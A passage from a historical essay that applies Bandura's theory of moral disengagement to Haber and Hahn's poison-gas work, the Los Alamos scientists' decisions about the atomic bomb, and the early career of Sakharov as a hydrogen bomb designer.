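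Haber relied on the narrow wording in the early 1920s, when he testified to a committee of the Reichstag, the German parliament. He argued that the chlorine attacks had used no projectiles, since the gas came from cylinders, and that Germany's later gas shells also contained explosives, so spreading gas was not their sole object. Friedrich and James call this a "legalistic shell game."

At best, the argument gets around the declaration, but releasing chlorine over a trench still looks like using poison. German lawyers replied after the war that the word "poison" in the 1907 rules did not cover gas, and earlier commentators had indeed thought mostly of poisoned wells, food and weapons. The lawyers also argued that the 1907 convention did not apply to the war, because it bound its parties only if every country in the fighting had joined it. But the ban on poison was older than either treaty.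 A legal database's commentary on the *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* describes the declaration as expressing customary rules against poison and unnecessary suffering, which do not depend on who has signed a treaty.

It is unclear whether the loophole influenced the choice of cylinders. According to Friedrich and James, Haber would have preferred shells but accepted cylinders because the army needed to save ammunition. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, attributes the idea of using canisters to Falkenhayn. Times Higher Education's *Good soldier who fed corn fields and killing fields*, a review of a Haber biography, lists finding ways around the Hague Convention among Haber's tasks, which suggests that the legal reasoning was part of the plan. If the army chose cylinders to save ammunition, the legal argument could still be correct, but it would not explain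 the choice.

Haber's fallback, if the legal argument failed, was to blame Falkenhayn for any breach of international law. He told the committee that Falkenhayn had apparently reviewed the legality of gas himself and had no doubt about it. This displacement of responsibility is unconvincing because Haber had proposed the chlorine attack, served on the staff of the gas troops' commander and promoted the weapon to skeptical generals.

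### Whether France used gas first

Haber's claim about the French was true in a limited sense. Friedrich and James confirm that French troops fired rifle grenades filled with ethyl bromoacetate in August 1914, but the gas was too thin to have much effect. The Western Front Association's *Professor Fritz Haber* classes the early French weapons as tear gas and lists similar German attempts, including an irritant in shrapnel shells in October 1914 and tear gas on the Russian front in January 1915. Ethyl bromoacetate is highly toxic in sufficient concentration, so the difference between an irritant and a lethal gas depended partly on dose, but it also depended on intent, and the German army intended to kill at Ypres.

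Haber argued that the French grenades and the German chlorine had the same purpose, to force the enemy out of his positions. Even if that is correct, it does not make the chlorine attack a reprisal. Historians have found no document from the time showing that the grenades prompted the German decision. The stalemate gave Falkenhayn sufficient motive, and he would probably have wanted a lethal gas even if the French had never fired a grenade.

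The Reichstag committee nevertheless accepted Haber's account. It concluded that both sides had silently treated the Hague rules as obsolete, and that France had broken them first, making Germany's response a lawful countermeasure. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, since a country cannot break a rule that is no longer in force. But lawyers often argue in the alternative, so the inconsistency does not prove that anyone was insincere.

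Germany's attack did much to create the threat that Haber had cited. He and the military leaders had ignored warnings from a few people that the Allies would retaliate. Britain and France had potent gases of their own within months. By the end of the war, gas shells made up about half of the artillery ammunition Germany fired, 35 percent of France's and 25 percent of Britain's. A German chemist who joined the program in 1917 could truthfully say that the enemy was using gas on German soldiers, whereas in January 1915 Hahn could have said this only about a few ineffective grenades.

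### Hahn and the Russian soldiers

Friedrich and James place Hahn among the scientists at Ypres. But according to a history on the website of Ouvry, a company that sells protective equipment, Hahn was in Champagne during the attack, studying whether gas could be released there, and took part in a release against Russian troops on June 12, 1915. Ouvry is a weak source, but the disagreement does not affect the most important passage in Hahn's memoir, which concerns the Eastern Front.

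Distillations' *For the Sake of Science* (2021) quotes Hahn's account at length. Hahn and his companions came upon Russian soldiers slowly dying from the gas and tried to help them breathe with their own rescue equipment, but could not save them. "I felt profoundly ashamed," Hahn wrote, adding that the experience made him and his companions realize how senseless war was.

Bandura's theory explains the shame well. Haber's arguments had persuaded Hahn when he was far from any victim, and seeing the dying men reactivated his self-sanctions. But Hahn afterwards supervised the production of gas munitions, tested masks, and filled canisters with diphosgene, the deadliest gas he had tested. His conclusion that war in general is senseless may have made this easier, because it allows a person to feel ashamed of what happened without concluding that he should have refused to do his own part in it.

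Later in the memoir, Hahn writes that constant work with such poisonous substances had numbed him and his colleagues until they had no scruples left. He adds that the enemy had by then adopted the same methods. The numbing he describes resembles Bandura's account of gradual disengagement, since Hahn's discomfort faded while the gases he handled became more dangerous.

Bandura describes people who begin with acts they can tolerate, but Hahn accepted a lethal weapon after a single conversation in which he had raised the main objection to it. In this he resembles Sergeant York, whose commander persuaded him that his principles allowed him to fight. The gradual process seems to explain why Hahn continued better than why he began. But he was also an officer in wartime, and Distillations attributes his persistence to duty. His memory of numbness is also convenient, because it suggests that the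 chemicals and the routine removed his scruples without any decision on his part.

### The claim that gas was humane

Haber never renounced gas. In his postwar lectures he argued that it worked mainly by breaking the enemy's nerve, and that by ending the stalemate it could have spared millions of men from artillery and machine guns. He also told the Reichstag committee that one could not die more pleasantly than by inhaling hydrogen cyanide, and contrasted this with the agonizing injuries from the French grenades. This is advantageous comparison with a carefully chosen example, since Germany relied mainly on chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas, which killed or injured people much more painfully.

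Many experts on both sides agreed that gas was humane. Benedict Crowell, the American director of munitions, pointed out that only 3 or 4 percent of gas casualties died once armies had masks and other protection. At Ypres, where the Allied soldiers had no protection, the reported figures imply that about one casualty in six died. Haber's defense therefore combines two claims that hold at different times, because gas could shorten the war only if it surprised an unprotected enemy, but was relatively unlikely to kill only once the enemy had protection.

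In *A Frontline Soldier on Poison Gas Warfare*, Tholl (1916), a miner drafted into the German artillery, wrote from a hospital bed that military technology would soon destroy whole armies "without bloodshed," by suffocating them. He was repeating reports of thousands of English dead that he could not check. But his bitter use of "without bloodshed" shows that a German could find Haber's comparison unpersuasive even during the war.

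The physicist Max Born refused every offer to join the gas work and developed radio equipment for aircraft instead. He later wrote that his concern was whether poison, which people had always regarded as a means of cowardly murder, could be a permissible weapon, not whether gas shells were crueler than high explosives. Without some limit, he argued, everything would soon be allowed. Haber's comparison with artillery does not rebut this objection, which did not depend on the number of casualties. The claim that France used gas first does not rebut it either, unless one thinks a limit no longer applies once somebody has crossed it.

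Born was not a pacifist, and his radio work helped the same army. His case suggests that a scientist could support the German war effort and still reject gas, at least if he had other useful work. Richard Willstätter, a chemist and friend of Haber's, chose a middle course by developing filters for gas masks. Masks saved lives, but this work was hard to separate from gas attacks. Troops who released gas needed protection from it, and Haber's institute developed irritants that could penetrate enemy filters and force soldiers to take off their masks.

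### Applying the four questions

Hahn clearly held the standard he broke. He raised the Hague rules before he joined, and his shame in the East suggests he cared about more than legality. It is much less certain that Haber held the same standard. His maxim was "In peace for mankind, in war for the fatherland," and if he sincerely believed it, he may have had no objection to gas that moral disengagement would need to suppress. He did claim to care about saving soldiers' lives, so it is fairer to judge him by that standard than by Hahn's.

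Hahn seems to have taken Haber's word about the French grenades, and nothing in his account suggests he asked whether they were comparable to a cloud of chlorine. Haber gave more thought to whether gas would shorten the war. In 1917 he told General Erich Ludendorff, one of Germany's top commanders, that using mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win within a year, before the Allies could copy it. To his credit, he was willing to argue against a weapon when the facts did not support his justification for it. But the same reasoning applied to chlorine in 1915, when the Allies had capable chemists and Germany had no assurance of a quick victory.

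Haber and Hahn had justified gas as a way to save lives by ending the war sooner. The war did not end quickly, and by early 1918 Haber was telling Hahn that Germany had lost it, yet both continued their gas work. They could argue that Allied gas had become a real danger and that German soldiers needed protection, which is a reasonable defense of work on masks but a weaker one of work on new poisons. After the war Hahn returned to research on radioactivity, while Haber arranged for secret military gas research to continue under the cover of pest control, with money from the German army. The original justification no longer applied in peacetime, so Haber's continued commitment is the best evidence that saving lives was not his only reason.

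Wartime records support part of Haber's later account. In a letter to the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius during the early enthusiasm for the war, he called the fighting a just defense and said that Germany had an "ethical duty" to defeat its enemies and secure a lasting peace. He believed in the cause before he had a gas program to defend. His letters also show that gas itself fascinated him, and he said it turned war from checkers into chess. A British collaborator recalled that for Haber the war years were "the greatest period of his life." This fits Bandura's prediction that people with a strong moral justification will take pride in harmful work, although rank, influence and an interesting technical problem could have produced the same pride.

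The main source on Hahn is his memoir, published more than fifty years later, after he had become a prominent opponent of nuclear weapons. He was not always a reliable witness. After the Second World War he denied that his colleague Lise Meitner had played any part in the discovery of fission, and he gave a false picture of German science under the Nazis. His account of the gas war is more credible because much of it is unflattering to him. The conversation with Haber is the least certain part, because Hahn attributes the arguments for gas to Haber, who had been dead for more than thirty years, and the objection to himself.

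## The atomic bomb scientists at Los Alamos, 1943–1945

Otto Hahn's discovery of nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938 gave physicists elsewhere good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such bombs were possible. The US Army took over the American program in 1942 and called it the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves commanded it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb from 1943. Makhijani (1995) writes in *“Always” the target?* that the scientists' overriding reason for joining was to have the bomb before Hitler did.

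By late 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos had found that German scientists had made almost no progress toward a bomb. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945. Los Alamos tested a bomb on July 16, and American aircraft dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on August 6 and 9. The original threat of a German bomb had disappeared, but the scientists still had their colleagues, their careers and an unfinished technical problem. Historians know of only one scientist who left because the threat was gone. The German gas chemists never faced this situation, because the Allies soon had gas too and the threat grew while the chemists worked.

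### Rotblat's argument for building the bomb

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Liverpool in April 1939 to work with James Chadwick. He had realized early that year that uranium might make a bomb, but he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction and tried to forget the idea. He could not, because he suspected that German scientists had fewer scruples. In the National Security Archive's 1998 *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he described the argument he used "to still my conscience" so that he could begin work on the bomb: if Hitler had the bomb, the only way to stop him from using it would be to have one too and threaten to retaliate.

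Working it out took Joseph Rotblat months of "mental torture," he said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989). In August 1939 he took his calculations to his former professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no mistake in them. Wertenstein said he would never do such work himself, but he refused to advise Rotblat. Germany invaded Poland days later and overran it within weeks. "My scruples were finally overcome," Rotblat wrote in a passage reprinted in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*.

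Rotblat's argument is a moral justification, and it includes the advantageous comparison typical of the rival-threat narrative, since it seemed better for both sides to have the bomb than for Hitler alone to have it. But it also looks much like honest reasoning, because Rotblat resisted the work for months, took his doubts to someone who might disagree with him, and changed his mind when the danger became much greater.

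Rotblat later called his deterrence argument a "rationalization", in a 1985 article quoted by Miller (2005) in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*. He pointed out that deterrence would not have worked on Hitler, whose last order from his Berlin bunker would probably have been to destroy London. Rotblat could have thought of this objection in 1939. Still, his argument had one great merit, which was that it depended on there being a German bomb, so he could find out that it no longer applied.

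Other scientists considered more than deterrence, even while Germany still looked dangerous. The same article cites a letter of May 25, 1943, in which Oppenheimer discussed with the physicist Enrico Fermi whether to poison food with radioactive strontium. Oppenheimer advised against trying it "unless we can poison food sufficient to kill a half a million men." The government's postwar history of the project mentioned such poisoning as something Germany might do. Rotblat believed that the same scientists would have found the plan barbaric in peacetime, and presumed they dropped it only because it was not feasible. The letter doesn't show whether Oppenheimer had misgivings. But in this wartime letter to a colleague, he treated half a million deaths as the minimum that would make the plan worthwhile, which is hard to reconcile with an active conscience about killing.

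Physicists could also oppose Hitler without building the bomb. Isidor Rabi, who was strongly anti-Nazi, declined to become Oppenheimer's associate director and continued his work on radar, much as Max Born had chosen to work on radio rather than poison gas in the First World War. Rabi told Oppenheimer that he did not want a weapon of mass destruction to be the culmination of three centuries of physics. His refusal was partial, since he still advised Los Alamos as a consultant.

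### Groves's remark and Rotblat's departure

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944 and lodged with the Chadwicks. He recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 article, that Groves came to dinner in March and said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt the project was betraying an ally.

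If Rotblat understood Groves correctly, the general saw the Soviet Union as a rival the bomb was meant to counter, whereas most of the scientists had come to Los Alamos because of Germany. Rotblat's accounts of the remark differ. In 1985 he wrote that Groves had called this "the real purpose," but admitted that he was unsure of the exact words. In the 1989 interview the phrase became "one purpose of this project." The first version would mean that Groves was using the German threat as a pretext, and the second that he was also planning for the postwar world. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, finds the remark plausible but also a little "too perfect."

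Rotblat stayed for another eight months. The size of the American effort had already convinced him that Germany was unlikely to succeed, but he could not rule out a German shortcut. Late in 1944 Chadwick told him about intelligence that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat dated this conversation to October in the 1989 interview and to November when speaking to Maurizi in *Il mio no all'atomica*. He told a writer for *The New York Review of Books* that this news, not Groves's remark, made him decide to leave.

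Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, reports findings he heard from Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that complicate this story. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves worried that foreign scientists would take secrets home. In December 1944 the British and Americans were quarreling over French members of the project who wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. It suited Chadwick to simplify matters by removing everyone who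 was not British from his team. Brown therefore argues that Rotblat's superiors pushed him out. He also points out that Rotblat spent some years after the war teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic program. Rotblat had warned readers in 1985 that he was leaving out "extraneous personal elements" that might be important.

Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos "far more complicated" than Rotblat's account, "but no less noble." Chadwick also wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool, where his experience with cyclotrons would help to revive the physics department. This makes his departure weaker evidence that the German threat was his real reason for the work, because he gave up less by leaving than the usual story suggests. But Rotblat may have wanted to leave as well, and the German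 threat explains better than any other motive why he had been unhappy with the work for most of the year.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat wondered why colleagues who had also joined because of Germany stayed, and he heard several reasons in conversations before and long after he left. The most common was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people part of a minority with a social conscience. He wrote that the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work.

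Leaving the decision to others is displacement of responsibility, and arguing that the bomb would save American lives is moral justification. Curiosity and concern for one's career are not really forms of moral disengagement. Curiosity is a motive for the work rather than an excuse for it, although postponing the debate until after the test helped scientists avoid the moral question. Someone who thinks a project is wrong but stays for the sake of a career is violating a moral standard they still hold. Rotblat's estimate of the majority is only an impression, because he could not discuss his reasons with anyone at Los Alamos once he had decided to leave.

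Some of those who stayed later said they had not thought about leaving. Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, told the BBC that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). He called it immoral that he had not reconsidered after Germany's defeat removed his reason for joining, but he did not condemn his original decision. Victor Weisskopf, another theorist, recalled that the thought of quitting had not even crossed his mind (quoted in Word and Silence, 2019, *Week of the Bomb Wednesday*).

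Feynman's account most closely matches the narrowing of attention that Bandura attributes to the division of labor, though it does not fit any of the eight mechanisms neatly. He did not redescribe the work, deny his part in it or blame the victims. The rival-threat narrative probably made it easier for him to narrow his attention. He had used that narrative to settle the moral question when he joined, so he felt no need to return to it. A justification can therefore keep self-sanctions inactive after it has stopped being true, as long as the person does not reexamine it.

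The pace of work also seems to have affected whether scientists dissented. Byers contrasts Los Alamos, where scientists were racing to finish the bombs, with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had largely solved their main problems by 1944 and began to discuss the postwar world. Most of the organized dissent came from Chicago, though a few strong-minded people there may also explain the difference.

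People also enjoyed working at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe, who led its theoretical division, said that they remembered it as "the great time of their lives." Bandura's theory predicts this kind of pride, but many of the staff were in their twenties and worked beside some of the world's best physicists, which would explain much of their enthusiasm without moral disengagement.

### Robert Wilson's meeting

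Robert Wilson, who headed the Research Division at Los Alamos and had been a pacifist before the war, publicly raised the question of why the scientists were still making a bomb when Germany was nearly defeated. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982), he describes putting up notices for a meeting called "Impact of the Gadget," which probably took place between January and April 1945. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About twenty people attended.

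Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He pointed out that a conference to organize the United Nations would soon open in San Francisco, and asked whether its delegates should plan the peace without knowing about the atomic bomb. The participants thought this would be dangerous, and suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically. They agreed that they should build and demonstrate the bomb so that "a true peace" could follow. Wilson called this a "rationalization."

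The argument for finishing the bomb so that the world would know about it had some merit. Governments do keep weapons secret, and Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whom Wilson considered almost the conscience of the project, was also urging openness between countries. But this new justification appeared just as the old one was failing, and it required the same work. The bomb was also supposed to be ready before the United Nations conference ended. Delegates signed the Charter on June 26, 1945, three weeks before the first test, and there is no sign that anyone at Los Alamos proposed stopping because the deadline had passed. The argument also did not support bombing a city, since a demonstration would have informed the world just as well.

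In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Day after Trinity*, a documentary about Oppenheimer, Wilson recalls feeling so ill after Hiroshima that he thought he would vomit. He gave up his security clearance and never worked on nuclear weapons again. He later regretted not leaving when Germany was defeated, and said that it was "as though we had been programmed" to finish the bomb. His account of the meeting contradicts this. He had stopped to ask why the work should continue, heard an answer and accepted it. This is moral justification, not automatic behavior. Like Hahn's memory of numbness, Wilson's description of being programmed makes it seem that he had less choice than he did.

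### Compartmentalization and the "gadget"

Groves enforced strict compartmentalization. Most employees at the uranium plants in Tennessee did not know that they were helping to make a bomb. The scientists at Los Alamos knew this and discussed technical problems with one another fairly freely, but they lacked information about intelligence, policy and targets. Wilson traveled to Chicago about once a month to exchange results. He heard scientists there talk about demonstrating the bomb, but even he did not know that they had made a formal proposal to the government.

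The scientists also did not know what Groves and his advisers had said about targets. On May 5, 1943, the committee that oversaw the project favored using the first bomb on a Japanese fleet in the Pacific harbor of Truk. A bomb that failed to explode there would sink in deep water, and the members thought the Japanese less likely than the Germans to learn from it. In April 1945 Groves wrote to the secretary of war that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan." When Makhijani told Bethe about the 1943 discussion half a century later, Bethe was "amazed," because he had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had believed the same.

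Makhijani acknowledges that the 1943 discussion was speculative and the evidence fragmentary. The discussion also does not show that officials had invented the German threat. They preferred a Japanese target partly because they feared that German scientists could make use of a dud, and three months later the committee warned that Germany might have a bomb first. But the scientists thought they were building a deterrent to Germany, while the officials were considering an attack on Japan. Byers notes that everyone knew Japan lacked the resources to build an atomic bomb. Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left if they had known what the officials were considering. Nobody can answer that, but very few left in 1945, when they did know, which suggests that the number would have been small.

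Ignorance that superiors impose counts as moral disengagement, in the form of distortion of consequences, only if people welcome it or avoid asking questions. The evidence on whether scientists at Los Alamos did so is mixed. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Rotblat recalled evening gatherings of twenty or more scientists who talked about dividing Germany after the war but tended to avoid the subject of the bomb. In 1998, however, he remembered colleagues discussing its use "quite a lot."

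The best-known euphemism at Los Alamos is "gadget," the scientists' word for the bomb. Wilson, in *A Reluctant Division Leader*, recalls that a reorganization in 1944 created a Gadget Division to develop the plutonium bomb. The word was useful for secrecy, so like the "disinfection crews" of 1915, it is weak evidence of euphemistic labeling. But unlike those crews, the scientists used the word among themselves, when they had nobody to deceive. It makes a weapon sound like a clever household device and may have helped them think of it that way. However, Wilson put it in the title of a meeting about the bomb's consequences, so it did not prevent him from thinking about them.

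### Saving lives in the war with Japan

The war with Japan gave the scientists a much better reason to continue than curiosity or momentum. American commanders planned to invade on November 1, 1945, and expected enormous losses. A scientist who believed the bomb would end the war sooner and save more people than it killed was weighing one moral principle against another, as Dahl and Waltzer describe. This part of the record looks more like reasoned judgment than disengagement.

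Haber had made a similar argument for gas, but the argument for the atomic bomb was stronger because the invasion of Japan was already scheduled and the Japanese could not retaliate with atomic bombs. The Allies had been able to copy Germany's use of chlorine within months.

The judgment may still have been wrong. Byers cites the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1 without the atomic bombs, an invasion or a Soviet attack. Historians still disagree about this, and the scientists could not have known the survey's findings in 1945, so a better test of their reasoning is whether they considered alternatives. The planned invasion was nearly three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, which was probably enough time for a demonstration first. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Einstein to write to Roosevelt,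 later argued that negotiation would have made the violence unnecessary.

Some defenses of the bombing were much less careful. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who later became its director, said that every August 6 he and his colleagues phoned each other to say, "They sure as hell deserved it!" The remark, quoted in San Diego Reader's *Scientists look back on the bomb 40 years later*, is plainly attribution of blame. "They" includes both the government that attacked Pearl Harbor and the civilians of Hiroshima. Agnew also argued that the second bomb was necessary to prove that the first had not been a freak event. That is a military claim that people can dispute with evidence, without deciding whether anyone deserved to die.

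Advantageous comparison appeared after the war, in responses to Oppenheimer's statement that physicists had "known sin." In *The Day after Trinity*, the physicist Freeman Dyson says that many people who had been at Los Alamos were furious. They replied that they had done an honest piece of technical work and were no guiltier than anyone else who built weapons to win the war. The comparison has some force, since conventional bombing had already killed hundreds of thousands of German and Japanese civilians, but it cannot show that either the physicists or the other weapon builders were innocent.

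### Who should decide how to use the bomb

Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton had an unusual chance to influence the decision about whether to use the bomb. They formed the scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee, which the secretary of war had set up to consider atomic policy. On June 16, 1945, they reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They added that scientists, although they had thought about atomic power for longer than most citizens, had no special competence in the political, social and military problems it raised.

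The disclaimer was partly correct. The physicists were not experts on Japan, and in a democracy elected leaders should make such decisions. The panel could respectably have declined to answer for that reason. Instead its members recommended using the bomb, which was a political and military judgment, and then said that scientists had no special ability to make such judgments. This let them influence the decision while treating the government as responsible for it, which is displacement of responsibility.

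Edward Teller, another Hungarian-born physicist at Los Alamos, reached a similar conclusion with more unease. Szilard had asked him to support a petition against using the bomb on Japan. Teller replied on July 2, 1945, that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the work was so terrible that no protest would save their souls. He admitted that he had worked on the bomb because it interested him, and did not claim to have acted from duty. But he would not support the petition, because he thought that nobody could outlaw any one weapon and that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. He argued that the accident of having worked out this dreadful thing should not give scientists a voice in how to use it. That responsibility had to pass to the people as a whole, who needed to know the facts.

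Teller clearly still blamed himself, and he used no euphemisms. His hope that combat use would frighten the world into peace is a moral justification that may or may not have been sound. His view that the public was responsible is displacement of responsibility, and it is flawed because the public could not take part in the decision to use the bomb. In July 1945 they did not know it existed and, if Teller's advice prevailed, would first learn of it when it destroyed a city. His letter does not mention Germany.

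The Franck Report, which a committee at the Chicago laboratory completed on June 11, reached the opposite conclusion about scientists' responsibility. Its chairman, the physicist James Franck, had served in Haber's gas unit in the First World War. He had joined the American project on condition that he could present his views on the bomb's use to the country's leaders. The panel had said that the scientists' long acquaintance with the subject did not specially qualify them, but Franck's committee believed it gave them "the obligation" to advise the government. The seven members, who included Szilard and Seaborg, opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited area. They warned that if the United States was the first to use "this new means of indiscriminate destruction," it would lose support abroad, start an arms race and damage the chances of international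 control. Compton forwarded the report with a covering note that, in Byers's opinion, he intended to weaken its effect.

Most of the committee's reasons were political, but Szilard wanted scientists to go on record with "their opposition on moral grounds." Seventy people at Chicago signed the final version of his petition in July. They wrote that they had worked on the bomb because they feared a German one, and that Germany's defeat had ended this danger. They asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard did not expect to stop the bombing. In a letter accompanying an early draft, he answered the claim that refusing changes nothing by noting that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest, and did not accept their defense that protest would have been useless. President Truman did not see the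 petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The signers had remained morally engaged, but they had not refused the work. Most of them objected to how the government might use a bomb they had already helped build, and by July 1945 the government no longer needed most of their help. Protesting was also easier than leaving, as Rotblat had, because they could do it together and keep their jobs. Still, they asked whether their original reason for the work still applied, which Feynman later blamed himself for not doing.

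### Applying the four questions at Los Alamos

Rotblat, Wilson and Teller all held a moral standard that the bomb seemed to violate. Rotblat had rejected such work before the war, Wilson had been a pacifist, and Teller condemned his own work while he was doing it. Feynman's case is less clear, because his self-criticism came decades later and concerns his failure to think, not the bomb itself. Wilson's 1946 essay *Co-operation or Chaos?* suggests that many physicists had little practice in applying moral standards to their work. Before the war, he wrote, he could have said that nuclear physics had "no immediate social function."

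Rotblat examined the German threat more carefully than most of his colleagues could. When Chadwick asked him whether Germany could poison London with radioactive material, he did the calculations and concluded that it was unrealistic. He also had access to intelligence through Chadwick. According to Maurizi's interview, the other scientists did not have the report that persuaded him to leave, so it would be unfair to blame them for staying in December 1944. They no longer had this excuse by May 1945, because everyone knew that Germany had surrendered.

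Rotblat and the petitioners in Chicago changed their conduct when the German threat changed. Most scientists at Los Alamos kept working. Some of them sincerely thought that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, so their staying does not prove that the German threat had been an excuse. But this was a different justification from the one that had brought them there, and many, like Feynman, seem not to have noticed the change. Groves had noticed it by March 1945, when he recorded that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" without removing the need to go ahead.

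Some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that possession of the bomb would make the Soviets more manageable. After the war, the justification no longer required an enemy. The introduction to *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, which he gave in November 1945, says he presented the bomb as inevitable and stressed the duty of scientists to expand human understanding and control of nature. His brother Frank, who had also worked on the bomb, was more careful when he later spoke in *The Day after Trinity*. He still thought the fear of fascism had been a valid reason to build the bomb, but said it would have been good to stop a little sooner, "maybe after VE day."

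Wartime records give only limited evidence of why Rotblat left Los Alamos. A box of his notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York as he was leaving, and he published his account only in 1985, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife, but that was partly a cover story that security officers demanded. A conflict between the records and his later account would therefore not show that the account was false.

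Teller later wrote that he had agreed with Szilard and wanted to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, but that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists should not use their prestige for political purposes. In his wartime letter to Szilard, however, Teller said that Szilard's objections had not convinced him, and gave the reasons as his own. He may have been repeating what Oppenheimer had told him, but only the later account presents him as a reluctant opponent of the bombing.

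## Andrei Sakharov and the Soviet hydrogen bomb

Fear of a German bomb had given American physicists a reason to build nuclear weapons, and the American bomb gave Soviet physicists a similar one. In June 1948, when the United States was still the only nuclear power, the Soviet government assigned a group under the physicist Igor Tamm to work on a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The group included Tamm's former student Andrei Sakharov, who was 27. Sakharov became one of the bomb's main designers and later the country's best-known dissident. He worked on weapons for twenty years, until the government removed him in 1968 over an essay on peace and intellectual freedom that had appeared abroad. The main source on his reasons for doing this work is his *Memoirs*, published in 1990, shortly after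 his death.

### A soldier for the balance of power

Sakharov refused to leave theoretical physics in 1946 and again in 1947. When he was assigned to the hydrogen bomb project in 1948, "nobody bothered to ask my consent," he recalled, as quoted in sakharov.space's online history of his life, *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*. He did not use this as an excuse. In another passage, in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he says that he had no real choice about the assignment but that the energy he brought to it was his own. He wrote that the physics was superb, but that he could have found other problems to amuse him. "The inner certainty that this work was indispensable" mattered most to him and, he thought, to Tamm and the others.

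Sakharov had not fought in the Second World War, and in his *Memoirs* he described feeling like a soldier in a new, scientific war. "We were possessed by a true war psychology," he wrote. He and his colleagues did not want the sacrifices of their poor and hungry country to be in vain, so the suffering the project had already caused became a reason to work harder on it.

In an autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books, Sakharov wrote that he had "no doubts about the vital importance of creating a Soviet superweapon," both for his country and for the balance of power in the world. Sakharov (1981), in *Autobiography*, repeats the point, saying "we were all convinced" of it. This belief in parity is a moral justification, but a different one from Joseph Rotblat's. Rotblat went to Los Alamos because he wanted a bomb to deter Hitler, so he lost his reason for the work when Germany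 abandoned its bomb project. Sakharov's justification didn't require a uniquely evil enemy. He believed the world was unsafe whenever one power had a monopoly, and that reason applies for as long as the rival keeps improving its weapons.

Lev Landau, a leading Soviet theorist, held a similar view. He had been in prison under Stalin but did some work for the hydrogen bomb project. A colleague whose recollections appear in Science for Peace heard him say many times in the 1960s that physicists had "saved the world from war." A former political prisoner had little reason to flatter the Soviet state, so the belief in parity was probably more than official loyalty. But it was easier for Landau to say this after some years of nuclear peace than it would have been to predict that peace.

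The American threat was also more real than the threat of a German bomb had been. Ilkaev (2021), a senior figure at the Russian weapons center where Sakharov worked, writes in *Эта работа* that the United States had ten times as many atomic weapons as the Soviet Union in 1953, and more than 1,800 bombers to carry them. The American hydrogen bomb, however, was partly a response to Soviet progress. Rotblat (2002) writes in *Dr Strangelove vs St Sakharov* that President Truman ordered a crash program because the Soviet atomic test had alarmed him. Tamm's group had already been working for more than a year when that test took place in August 1949.

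Sakharov later called his early position "practically a mirror image" of Edward Teller's, since only the names of the countries and the slogans differed. Like Sakharov, American weapons designers believed in deterrence. If two men on opposite sides can sincerely give the same justification, their sincerity is no evidence that either was right. Each could also point to the other's work as proof of the danger.

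### The illusory world

Sakharov was willing to voice his moral standards at some risk. When a secret police general invited him to join the Communist Party in 1948, he refused and condemned the mass arrests of innocent people and the brutal treatment of the peasants. From 1950 he lived in a closed town that the physicists called "the Installation." Prisoners had built it, and until 1953 long lines of them passed his curtained windows every morning with guard dogs behind them.

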